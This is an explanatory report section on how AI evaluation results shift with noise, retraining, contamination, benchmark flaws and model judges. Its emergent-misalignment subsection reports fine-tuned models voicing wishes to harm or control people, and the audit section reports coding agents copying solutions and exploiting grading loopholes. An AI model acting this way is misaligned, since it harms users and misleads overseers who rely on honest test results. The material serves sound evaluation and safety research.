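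log( p / (1 − p) ) = a − d,

where p is the system's chance of success, a is its ability and d is the question's difficulty. A system with an ability of 1.4 has an 80% chance on a question of average difficulty, where d is 0. Its chance is 35% when d is 2 and 97% when d is −2. The method is "mixed" because it treats the systems as fixed and the questions as random draws from a larger population.

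NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, reports that the three approaches gave about the same accuracy estimates for each system on GPQA-Diamond, but intervals of different widths. The simple formula gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy. Averaging several runs per question made them narrower, and the mixed model made them narrower still. This extra precision depends on assumptions about how difficulty varies, and could be false if those assumptions are wrong. Two systems may also differ clearly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population, according to the summary.

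The mixed model also separates the variance between repeats of the same question from the variance between questions. The tested systems averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. But results varied less between repeats and more between questions on the penguin task than on the fallacies task. Adding repeats would therefore improve the estimate more on the fallacies task, while adding questions would improve it more on the penguin task.

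None of these intervals accounts for bias in how the test items were chosen, as when a launch test is made up of messages that the retailer's staff happened to save.

### Comparing results on the same items

Testers can often detect a smaller change by using the same items in both tests. Suppose the assistant gets 400 of 500 messages right in one test and 385 of 500 in a later one, a fall from 80% to 77%. If the tests used different messages, the standard error of the difference is 2.6 points, and chance could easily explain the fall.

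If testers used the same messages in both tests, they can count the messages whose result changed. When the system is unchanged, a message is as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so the direction of each change is like a coin toss. The next table shows two ways the same 3-point fall could arise.

| Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Standard error of the fall | Chance of a split this uneven with nothing changed |
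|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 1.2 points | about 2% |
| 92 | 77 | 2.6 points | about 28% |

If 25 messages change result one way and 10 the other, there is fairly good evidence of a real change, but there is little if the counts are 92 and 77. Testers should expect counts like the second pair when a message's first result doesn't help predict its second, in which case reusing the same messages brings no benefit.

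In general, if r is the correlation between the two sets of results, the paired standard error is

SE(A − B) = √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B) ).

When both scores have a standard error of 1.8 points, a correlation of 0.5 between them reduces the standard error of the difference from 2.5 to 1.8. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that, for many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score, as in this example. Two versions of the same assistant will often agree on more items than two unrelated models do, so the reduction could be larger for the retailer.

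Averaging several runs per question can help testers detect even smaller differences between models. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, has 164 questions. For two typical models that get about half of them right, Wang calculates that a difference must reach 11 points to be significant at the 5% level if testers ignore the pairing. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

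Zhou, Wen and colleagues found less benefit from repeated runs. In their data, about 80% of problems either passed on all five runs or failed on all five. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. But they used a temperature of 0.3, while Wang found the most variation between runs at temperatures of 0.7 to 1. They were also estimating how well one model would do on new problems, where differences in difficulty matter a lot. In a paired comparison, both versions answer the same questions, so much of the effect of difficulty cancels out and variation between runs makes up more of the remaining uncertainty. Repeated runs are therefore more useful for finding out whether the assistant has changed than for estimating how well it handles messages in general.

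### Measuring the noise floor

The simplest way to measure a noise floor is to test the unchanged system twice on the same items and count the disagreements. If an item has a chance p of success, two attempts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of one attempt. So if the two runs disagree on a share d of n items, the standard deviation of the score from run to run is about

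√( d / (2n) ).

Suppose two runs of the assistant disagree on 40 of 500 messages. Then d is 0.08, and the standard deviation is 0.9 points for one run and 1.3 points for the difference between two runs. A fall of 3 points on the same messages would therefore be unusual. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a similar check, in which researchers compare two samples from the same model before they claim that a model has drifted.

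Counting disagreements item by item uses the data much better than comparing overall scores. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions and five runs, the variance estimate from overall scores was about 500 times as variable as the one from individual questions. But testers often have only a few overall scores. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) ran each unmodified agent three times and judged most modified agents by comparing a single run of each with the resulting spread. With only three scores, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

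The item-by-item method assumes that chance affects each item separately, but if the order database slows down for an hour, many messages in the same run may fail together. Two runs on a quiet morning would miss this, and the retailer would set the noise floor too low. Repeating the test at different hours and on different days would capture more of the variation that customers experience.

Once testers know the standard deviation σ between runs, they can work out how many runs they need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% significance level, each version needs about

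2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

runs. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points in the SWE-bench study, a difference of 2 points takes nine runs of each agent and a difference of 1 point takes 36. The agents would have to attempt all 500 tasks in every run, and even then the result would apply only to those tasks.

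## Changes in the training data

A vendor can change a training set by adding new kinds of example, replacing old material or correcting labels. Test items can also get into the training set by accident. After retraining, the model may perform differently, the old tests may predict its behaviour less well, or both.

### Coverage, age and labels

A model learns little about conditions that rarely appear in its training data. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model on 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed English text and tested it on 7,731 facts, such as which country has Warsaw as its capital. The text mentioned both entities together more than ten times for only 601 of these facts. The model chose the right answer from an average of about 32 candidates 3.6% of the time, which is close to guessing.

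If the vendor adds Spanish conversations to the message assistant's training set, performance on Spanish messages will probably rise. Predictive power changes too, because a predictor built from the launch results will now underestimate that performance. An English-only test would not detect either change.

Newer data can improve answers about recent products and policies, but they can also spoil the tests, because a recent crawl of the web may pick up tests published before it. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, looked at 12 language models and 11 benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, every one of the models was recent enough to have seen the items. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring how well models predict newly published text. (A training set can also go out of date without changing,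 but then the change is in the environment.)

Wrong labels teach a model wrong answers. They are common when developers scrape data from the web and pay non-experts to label it, according to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025). If the retailer's clerks mislabelled old messages at random, the assistant would probably get somewhat worse at everything. If they filed every complaint about a late refund under delivery, it would get worse mainly at those complaints. The launch forecasts would then be badly wrong for them but still right for most messages. If the testers took their reference answers from the same archive, the test score might not fall.

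### Test items in the training data

Contamination means that test items have entered the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this happens. Web crawls pick up published benchmark files or blog posts that discuss the questions. Fine-tuning sets may include similar questions and answers, and some developers deliberately add test items to raise their models' scores.

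Suppose the assistant gets 78% of new messages right, and the vendor then fine-tunes it on an archive that contains 200 of the retailer's 500 test messages, with their answers. The assistant memorises those 200 and gets them all right. If it still gets 78% of the other 300 right, its test score rises to 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 78 = 86.8%. But it still gets only 78% of customers' new messages right, so a forecast based on the test score is now about 9 points too high.

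Forecasts for individual messages also get worse. If many of the memorised messages contain several questions, a predictor trained on the results will wrongly learn that the assistant handles such messages well. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that memorised items are also worse at distinguishing strong models from weak ones. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the vendor cannot detect the problem from its usual training measurements, because contamination and real improvement both raise the scores.

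Training on benchmark questions can raise scores substantially even with little data. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. It averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks after training on 15,000 clean examples, and 53.3% after training on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of those benchmarks. On Minerva Math, one of the six, the contaminated version scored 44.5%, while a version trained on 1.2 million clean examples scored 37.5%.

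*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured contamination in four recent base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer, and neither was in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K and 96.3% of HumanEval, including a misspelling of "example" in one HumanEval problem.

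The researchers then recalculated each model's average score on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval items leaked | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. But the adjusted score is not an estimate of its real ability, because the model might have solved some leaked items without having seen them. Its GSM8K score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%, yet the published figures imply that it correctly answered about 86% of the questions it did not recite and 92% of those it did. The inflation could therefore be much smaller than the 74-point drop. It could also be larger than the 5 points between 86% and 91%, since the model may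 have seen the questions it did not recite in training too.

Changing familiar tasks slightly tests predictive power more directly. The same researchers ran two finished models on 89 programming tasks and on modified versions with different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the fall may be because the modified tasks were harder, but there are other signs that Kimi-K3.1-Pro had been exposed to test material. On nine of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, its output included rules that appeared only in the hidden grading tests. This happened on one task with its predecessor, Kimi-K3. An automatic judge was used to count these cases.

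Contamination may matter less for ranking models than for predicting how well they will do. Xiao and Cheng compared results on original and paraphrased questions, expecting a model that had memorised the original wording to do worse on the paraphrase. They checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Test leakage raised accuracy on the original wording by an average of 18.7 points relative to the paraphrase, while fine-tuning on legitimate training data had almost no effect. For 47 public models, the rankings on original and paraphrased questions correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

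Those models came from families such as Llama-2 and Qwen1.5, which are much older than ERNIE-5.5, so newer models may differ more in how much they have memorised. The method also fails to detect models that have memorised the paraphrases. A reliable ranking may be enough for the retailer to choose the best of several models, but it doesn't show how often the assistant will be right, which the retailer needs to know to state an operational envelope.

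### Narrow fine-tuning with wide effects

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a language model on bad examples from one narrow subject makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues reported this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025; further version 2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. When asked about unrelated subjects, the resulting model sometimes produced statements about wanting to harm or control people, while a model fine-tuned on secure code did not.

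The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the original study found a rate of 20% on eight questions that the researchers had picked for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Researchers at OpenAI found the same effect with other kinds of bad examples. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 incorrect answers in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of incorrect answers caused misalignment, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. When someone asked the model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

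Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect answers while keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code it took 75%. Bad labels in one subject can therefore affect a model's behavior well beyond that subject. The damage was easy to reverse, and about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment caused by insecure code.

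The effect is less consistent in other models. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each with different random seeds (the numbers that start a computer's random choices). Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned than versions trained on secure code in both runs, and three others did in one run. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training earlier would have prevented misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the skill being taught.

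Both of the consistently affected models have more than 200 billion weights, but smaller models can become misaligned when trained on other data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 7 to 27 billion weights on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice and measured misalignment rates of 17% to 35%.

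Researchers disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues argue that a model learns many characters, or personas, from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the malicious ones. They found a feature of GPT-4o's internal activity that was strongest on text by morally questionable characters. Increasing it made the original model misaligned, and reducing it made misaligned models behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a misalignment rate of 0% when a small set of persona-related directions was removed from a model's activity throughout fine-tuning, compared with 27.7% without the removal.

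In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) attribute emergent misalignment to ordinary generalisation from the training examples. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each test prompt was to the fine-tuning data. Prompts closer to the data got more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Prompting a model to play an evil character did not produce this pattern. Putting the same content into code instead of advice reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

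These results are evidence against the idea that every bad dataset strengthens a single "evil persona". When Li and colleagues took the direction associated with misalignment from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned. But personas could still be part of the explanation if different datasets strengthen different ones. Either way, developers can calculate the distance measure before fine-tuning to see which subjects are most at risk. The measure is probably less accurate for a single prompt than −0.73 suggests, because the researchers averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer of each model.

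Emergent misalignment changes both performance and predictive power. A vendor that fine-tunes the assistant on a few thousand conversations about refunds should therefore rerun the tests on every subject. Tests on refunds alone could show the improvement the vendor wanted but miss problems on other subjects.

### Different models from the same data

The three models that became misaligned with only one of two seeds illustrate a more general problem. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on ordinary test data. The seed affects details such as the starting weights, so it helps determine which of these models the developers get.

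D'Amour and colleagues used stress tests to find the differences. These tests check behaviour that an ordinary test does not. For the message assistant, a stress test could compare accuracy on short and long messages, use messages from a new country, or change a customer's name and check that the answer stays the same. The researchers tested systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, and in every field they found models that performed alike on ordinary data but differently under stress tests, even when only an arbitrary choice, such as the seed, had changed.

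With underspecification, the training data are compatible with both good and bad solutions, so one training run may produce a sound model and the next a faulty one. A flaw in the data themselves is a different problem. In one study, a system for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Any model trained to do well on those images would learn to use the ink, whatever the seed.

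Comparing one model trained on old data with one trained on new data therefore cannot isolate the effect of the data. Suppose the vendor trains five assistants on the old data with different seeds. All score about 90% on the ordinary test, but on messages from a new country they score 71%, 64%, 69%, 58% and 68%. The mean is 66% and the standard deviation is 5.1 points. If a single assistant trained on the new data scores 60% on those messages, the new data may have had no effect. The vendor would need to train several assistants on each dataset and compare the averages. The formula for the number of runs still applies, with σ as the standard deviation between seeds.

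Training several versions is practical for small fine-tuning jobs but very expensive for a large model trained from scratch. It also measures only the typical effect of the data. Customers will use one particular model, so the vendor has to stress-test that one as well.

### A bound on the effect of retraining

Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, ask how much performance on old data can change when developers replace a model with one trained on shifted data. Their example is a medical imaging model trained at Hospital A. Its developers train a new version on images from Hospital B's scanners, and they need to know whether it will do worse on Hospital A's patients.

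The measure of performance is risk, which is the average loss, so lower is better. Let R_old(Q) be the old model's risk on the old population and R_old(Q′) the new model's risk on the same population. The bound is

|R_old(Q′) − R_old(Q)| ≤ G + G′ + D + C.

Each term on the right is one step on a path from the old model's risk to the new model's. The table gives made-up values for the hospitals.

| Term | What it compares | Risks | Size |
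|---|---|---|---|
| G, old model's generalisation gap | Old model on all Hospital A patients and on its training sample | 0.20 and 0.18 | 0.02 |
| D, model-change term | Old model and new model, each on its own training sample | 0.18 and 0.15 | 0.03 |
| G′, new model's generalisation gap | New model on its training sample and on all Hospital B patients | 0.15 and 0.19 | 0.04 |
| C, covariate-shift term | New model on all Hospital B patients and on all Hospital A patients | 0.19 and 0.26 | 0.07 |

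The step sizes add up to 0.16, while the risk at Hospital A rose by 0.06, from 0.20 to 0.26. The bound is larger because it adds every step's size, even though some steps raise the risk and others lower it.

D still combines the effect of a new model with that of a new sample. Anjidani and colleagues separate the two by running the old model on the new sample. If the old model's risk on that sample is 0.24, the change of sample accounts for 0.06 and the change of model for 0.09, and the total bound grows to 0.28. They estimate the effect of the new model from the average distance between the two models' outputs. They estimate the effects of the shift by multiplying the distance between the two sets of inputs by the models' sensitivity to changes in input.

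Researchers tested a score based on model change and covariate shift for blocking harmful updates. They started with an image classifier trained on photographs and fine-tuned 20 candidate replacements on sketches. The score's rank correlation with the actual harm on photographs was 0.94, and one threshold separated harmful from harmless updates perfectly, giving an AUROC of 1. A simple baseline using the models' own confidence did almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.98.

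The bound uses the absolute size of the change, so it cannot show whether the new model is better or worse. Its terms are upper limits, not shares of the change. In the example, the term for covariate shift is 0.07, although the total rise is only 0.06. The bound also covers only covariate shift, not label or concept shift. The researchers cannot calculate a model's greatest possible sensitivity, so they substitute a high value observed on real examples. If the true maximum is higher, the bound is no longer guaranteed.

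The bound may also be loose for small shifts. In a theoretical example with a linear model, Anjidani and colleagues say that the bound and the true change both grow in proportion to the shift. But they show that the model's weights change in proportion to the square of the shift. The shift affects the risk on old data only through the weights, so halving a small shift should cut the true change to about a quarter, while the bound falls only by half.

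### Tracing behaviour back to training examples

If the assistant starts to promise refunds that the retailer does not offer, the vendor may want to know which training examples caused this. The direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes. Doing this for every example is impractical with a large model, because each one would need its own training run.

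Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a training example z and a test case z′, the estimate is

I(z, z′) = g(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z).

Here g(z) is the gradient, which describes how the loss on z changes when each weight changes slightly. Two examples get a high score if the same changes to the weights would reduce the loss on both. H describes how the gradients change as the weights change, and so how much the weights would change if the example counted for less in training.

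H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 100 million weights it contains 10¹⁶ numbers. Practical methods either leave it out, as GradSim does, or estimate a simplified version from a pass through training data, as TrackStar and K-FAC do. Scoring also takes a lot of computation, so Sindlinger and colleagues scored samples of about five million sentences instead of their whole dataset. Other methods retrain the model on many random subsets of the data, but *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) notes that this takes too much computation even for moderately sized models.

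The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which is rarely true for large neural networks. To see how well it works anyway, Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of small language models, one on a full dataset and one on the same dataset without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern. Comparing the two models let them check that the removed sentences had taught the fact or pattern. They then tested whether influence functions could find those sentences. On average the high-scoring sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern, and the results varied with the method and model size.

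Evidence from larger models is also mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring ones in only 30% to 55% of cases. They also cite a study in which TrackStar was worse than an ordinary keyword search at finding text that supported a fact. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several recent studies found that influence scores were only weakly related to what happened when researchers changed the data. Different methods can also identify different examples, so *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns against relying on only one kind of method.

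Documents that look relevant to a behavior may not have caused it. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that activated the features behind emergent misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. Before concluding that a high-scoring batch of conversations caused the refunds, the vendor should therefore retrain without the whole batch, using several random seeds.

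## Changes in the test data and the scoring

The message assistant's score can fall from 90% to 78% even if neither the model nor the customers' messages change. Suppose the assistant got 450 of 500 launch messages right, and the retailer's testers then changed the test in four steps.

| Change to the test | Right answers | Messages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (launch test) | 450 | 500 | 90% |
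| Swap 100 messages, of which it got 95 right, for 100 new ones, of which it gets 65 right | 420 | 500 | 84% |
| Correct 15 reference answers that had matched the assistant's mistakes | 405 | 500 | 81% |
| Remove 50 near-duplicates, of which it got 45 right | 360 | 450 | 80% |
| Adopt a stricter grading program, which rejects nine answers that the old one accepted | 351 | 450 | 78% |

Customers get exactly the same service throughout.

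If testers change only the reference answers or the grading program, they can regrade the assistant's stored answers. The answers stay the same, so any difference in the results comes from the scoring. If they add or reword messages, they have to run the assistant again.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a change to the scoring and a change to the test data. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. In January 2026, Epoch found a fault in the grader for one problem, regraded the stored answers and credited five model configurations with solving it. Epoch also corrected an error in the question for a second problem and reran every model that had scored above 10%, of which only two solved it. Tier 4 scores came from 48 private problems, so each problem is worth about 2 percentage points,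 and the two repairs could raise a model's score by up to about 4.

Scoring rules also have to cover missing answers. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% on Tier 4, three of the 48 problems counted as wrong because the connection to the model kept failing. Leaving them out would have made the score 20%.

### Repeating the collection of ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers long used to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They gathered photographs from Flickr and asked crowd workers which ones showed a given object. Classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed largely the same.

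Each extra point on the old test went with slightly more than one extra point on the new test. This is evidence against the explanation that the old scores were partly luck because researchers had spent years keeping whichever classifiers did best on the same test photographs. If that were the cause, gains on the old test should have shrunk on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder and that the classifiers did not generalise well to them.

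Accuracy also depended on which photographs the team chose. A photograph's selection frequency is the share of workers who said it showed the object. When the team matched the new photographs to the old ones on this measure, average accuracy fell by about 12 points. When they required a higher selection frequency, it fell by about 3 points, and when they took only the most frequently selected photographs, it rose by about 2.

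Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that the matching was biased. Each selection frequency was an estimate from a small number of workers. Suppose eight out of ten workers select a photograph. If it came from a pool where most photographs are clear, its true frequency is probably close to 80%. If it came from a pool with many unclear photographs, it is more likely to be an unclear one that eight workers happened to select. The new pool contained more unclear photographs, so the matched test was harder than it appeared. After correcting for this, about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point fall they studied remained unexplained. Most of the fall therefore seems to have come from a harder test, although its makers had tried to keep the difficulty the same.

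### Audits of recent benchmarks

A test can also contain items that no correct answer would pass. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, the agent sees a description of the bug but not the tests that check its fix. Each project's programmers wrote most of these tests to check their own fix, so the tests may require details that the description doesn't mention.

OpenAI tried to remove such problems when it built SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many flaws remained. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

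In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected working repairs. For example, one test imports a function called "get_annotation", which the description does not mention, so a repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also check whether two others have been fixed. A further 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

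The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because its model often failed them. About 82 of these were flawed, or 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems. The audit did not cover the other 362, and it was unlikely to find tests that accept faulty repairs, since those tests let a model succeed. If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%. Flawed tests may partly explain why the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. But OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, perhaps because the model had seen the solutions or related release notes in training.

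OpenAI recommended that developers use another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents investigated these, a researcher checked their findings, and OpenAI counted 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate review of each flagged task by five engineers found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

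The two counts are not fully independent, because both reviews covered only the tasks that the filter had flagged, and the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming a first opinion. The counts also leave out any flaws the filter missed in the other 445 tasks. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. "Unsolvable" is a narrower category than "broken", which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

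A count of broken tasks therefore doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low. Strict tests lower scores, while tests that check too little raise them by accepting incomplete repairs. The engineers chose tests that check too little as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Scores can also be too high because the agents being tested cheat. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) cites an audit of five other benchmarks in which agents could pass more than 15% of tasks by exploiting loopholes.

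The largest correction was to FrontierMath. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, the final share of problems with errors was 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Every score rose, but the rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

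Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 19% on the uncorrected version. The 69-point gap includes both the difference between the models and the effect of the corrections, and the two scores alone are not enough to separate them.

In all three cases, the organisation that ran the audit had a stake in the benchmark. OpenAI's own models compete on the two coding tests, and the first audit examined only tasks that a model had failed, so it was bound to find mainly flaws that make models look worse than they are. Epoch corrected its own FrontierMath problems and has published only 12 of them, so outsiders cannot check most of the corrections. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to part of it.

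### Model judges

A grading program can check whether the assistant filed a message under the right category, but not whether its reply to a customer was helpful. Testers often use a second language model to judge replies, and two such models can give the same replies very different grades.

In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five language models answer the 80 questions in MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Each model then graded all the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows the average grades that three of the models gave.

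| Model that answered | Graded by Qwen | Graded by GPT | Graded by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.20 | 8.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.67 | 8.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 7.91 | 8.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 6.90 | 7.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 6.09 | 5.99 |

Qwen ties for first place when it is the judge. If Claude were the judge instead, Qwen's score would fall by two points and Gemini's would rise by 0.66.

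Adding more questions does not solve this problem. With one judge and one answer to each of n questions, the variance of a model's score is

( V_between + V_within + V_residual ) / n + V_judge.

V_between and V_within are again the variances between questions and between repeated answers, and V_judge is the variance in average strictness between judges. V_residual covers everything else, such as a judge's dislike of one particular answer. For Qwen's answers, the first part is (1.53 + 0.27 + 1.49) / 80 = 0.04, while V_judge is 0.95. The choice of judge accounted for more than 94% of the variance for each of the five models.

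Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating the judges, so that each grades an equal share of the answers and differences in their average strictness cancel out. In a simulation with five gradings per question, a single judge and the full panel disagreed on the top model 51% of the time. Rotation reduced this to 20% with the same number of gradings. However, the panel's average is only a reference point, and it retains any bias that all five judges share. The judges agreed more on MindEval, a test of mental-health support with more specific grading criteria, where four of the five produced the same ranking.

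*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found a similar pattern in AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Three judges rated 141 answers from four models as safe or unsafe, using several wordings of the instructions. The variance of the average score broke down as follows.

| Source of variance | Share |
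|---|---|
| Some judges are stricter than others | 43.8% |
| Some answers are safer than others of the same type | 20.8% |
| Judges disagree about particular answers | 16.7% |
| Judges react differently to the wording of their instructions | 12.4% |
| All other sources | about 6% |

The three sources that involve judges add up to 73%. Leaving out any one judge gave totals between 68% and 83%, so no single judge produced the result. The study used answers to only 36 prompts, and MLCommons pays Messing's salary. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance.

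A large test can be misleading if its analysis ignores differences between judges. Messing simulated 95% confidence intervals based on one judge and one wording, and checked how often they contained the average over three judges and five wordings. With 100 comparisons per model, they did so about as often as they should, but with 2,000 they did so only 78% of the time. The extra data narrowed the intervals but left them centred on one judge's scores.

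If the retailer keeps the same judge, the judge's strictness affects the scores before and after a change equally, so the scores remain comparable. They may not be comparable if someone replaces the judge or its vendor updates it. AILuminate used a panel of judges in version 1.0 and has used a single evaluator trained by MLCommons since version 1.2, so a system's scores on the two versions may differ even if its answers are equally safe.

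Even an unchanged judge is not perfectly consistent. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a task differed from its majority verdict. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reversed the majority in 25% of the cases tested. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for the retailer's replies. The retailer can check its judge by storing a few hundred replies and having the judge regrade them from time to time. If the grades change more than they usually do between gradings, something about the judge has changed.

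### Linking two tests through a common reference

When a test has changed, running an old model on the new test can make the scores comparable again. Suppose model A scores 70% on the old test and 60% on the new one, while model B scores 75% on the new one. The new test is harder, and B's gain over A on the same test is 75 − 60 = 15 points, rather than the 5 points found by comparing A's old score with B's new one.

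B's 15-point gain over A was measured on the new test. Testers can claim that B would have gained as much on the old test, and so scored 85%, only if they assume that changing the test shifts both models' scores by the same number of points.

They need the same assumption if model A is no longer available. In that case they can use a third model, C, that has taken both tests:

gain = (B on new − A on old) − (C on new − C on old).

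If C fell from 65% to 55%, the gain is again (75 − 70) − (55 − 65) = 15 points. This estimate is less precise because it adds the difference between B and C on one test to the difference between C and A on the other.

"Alike" can also mean more than one thing. It can mean an equal change in percentage points, but this fails near the top of the scale, since a model that scores 95% on the new test cannot have scored 105% on the old one. It can instead mean an equal change in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the proportion of right answers. Model A's fall from 70% to 60% lowers its log-odds by 0.44. Adding 0.44 to B's log-odds on the new test gives an estimated 82% on the old test instead of 85%, which makes the gain on the old test 12 points.

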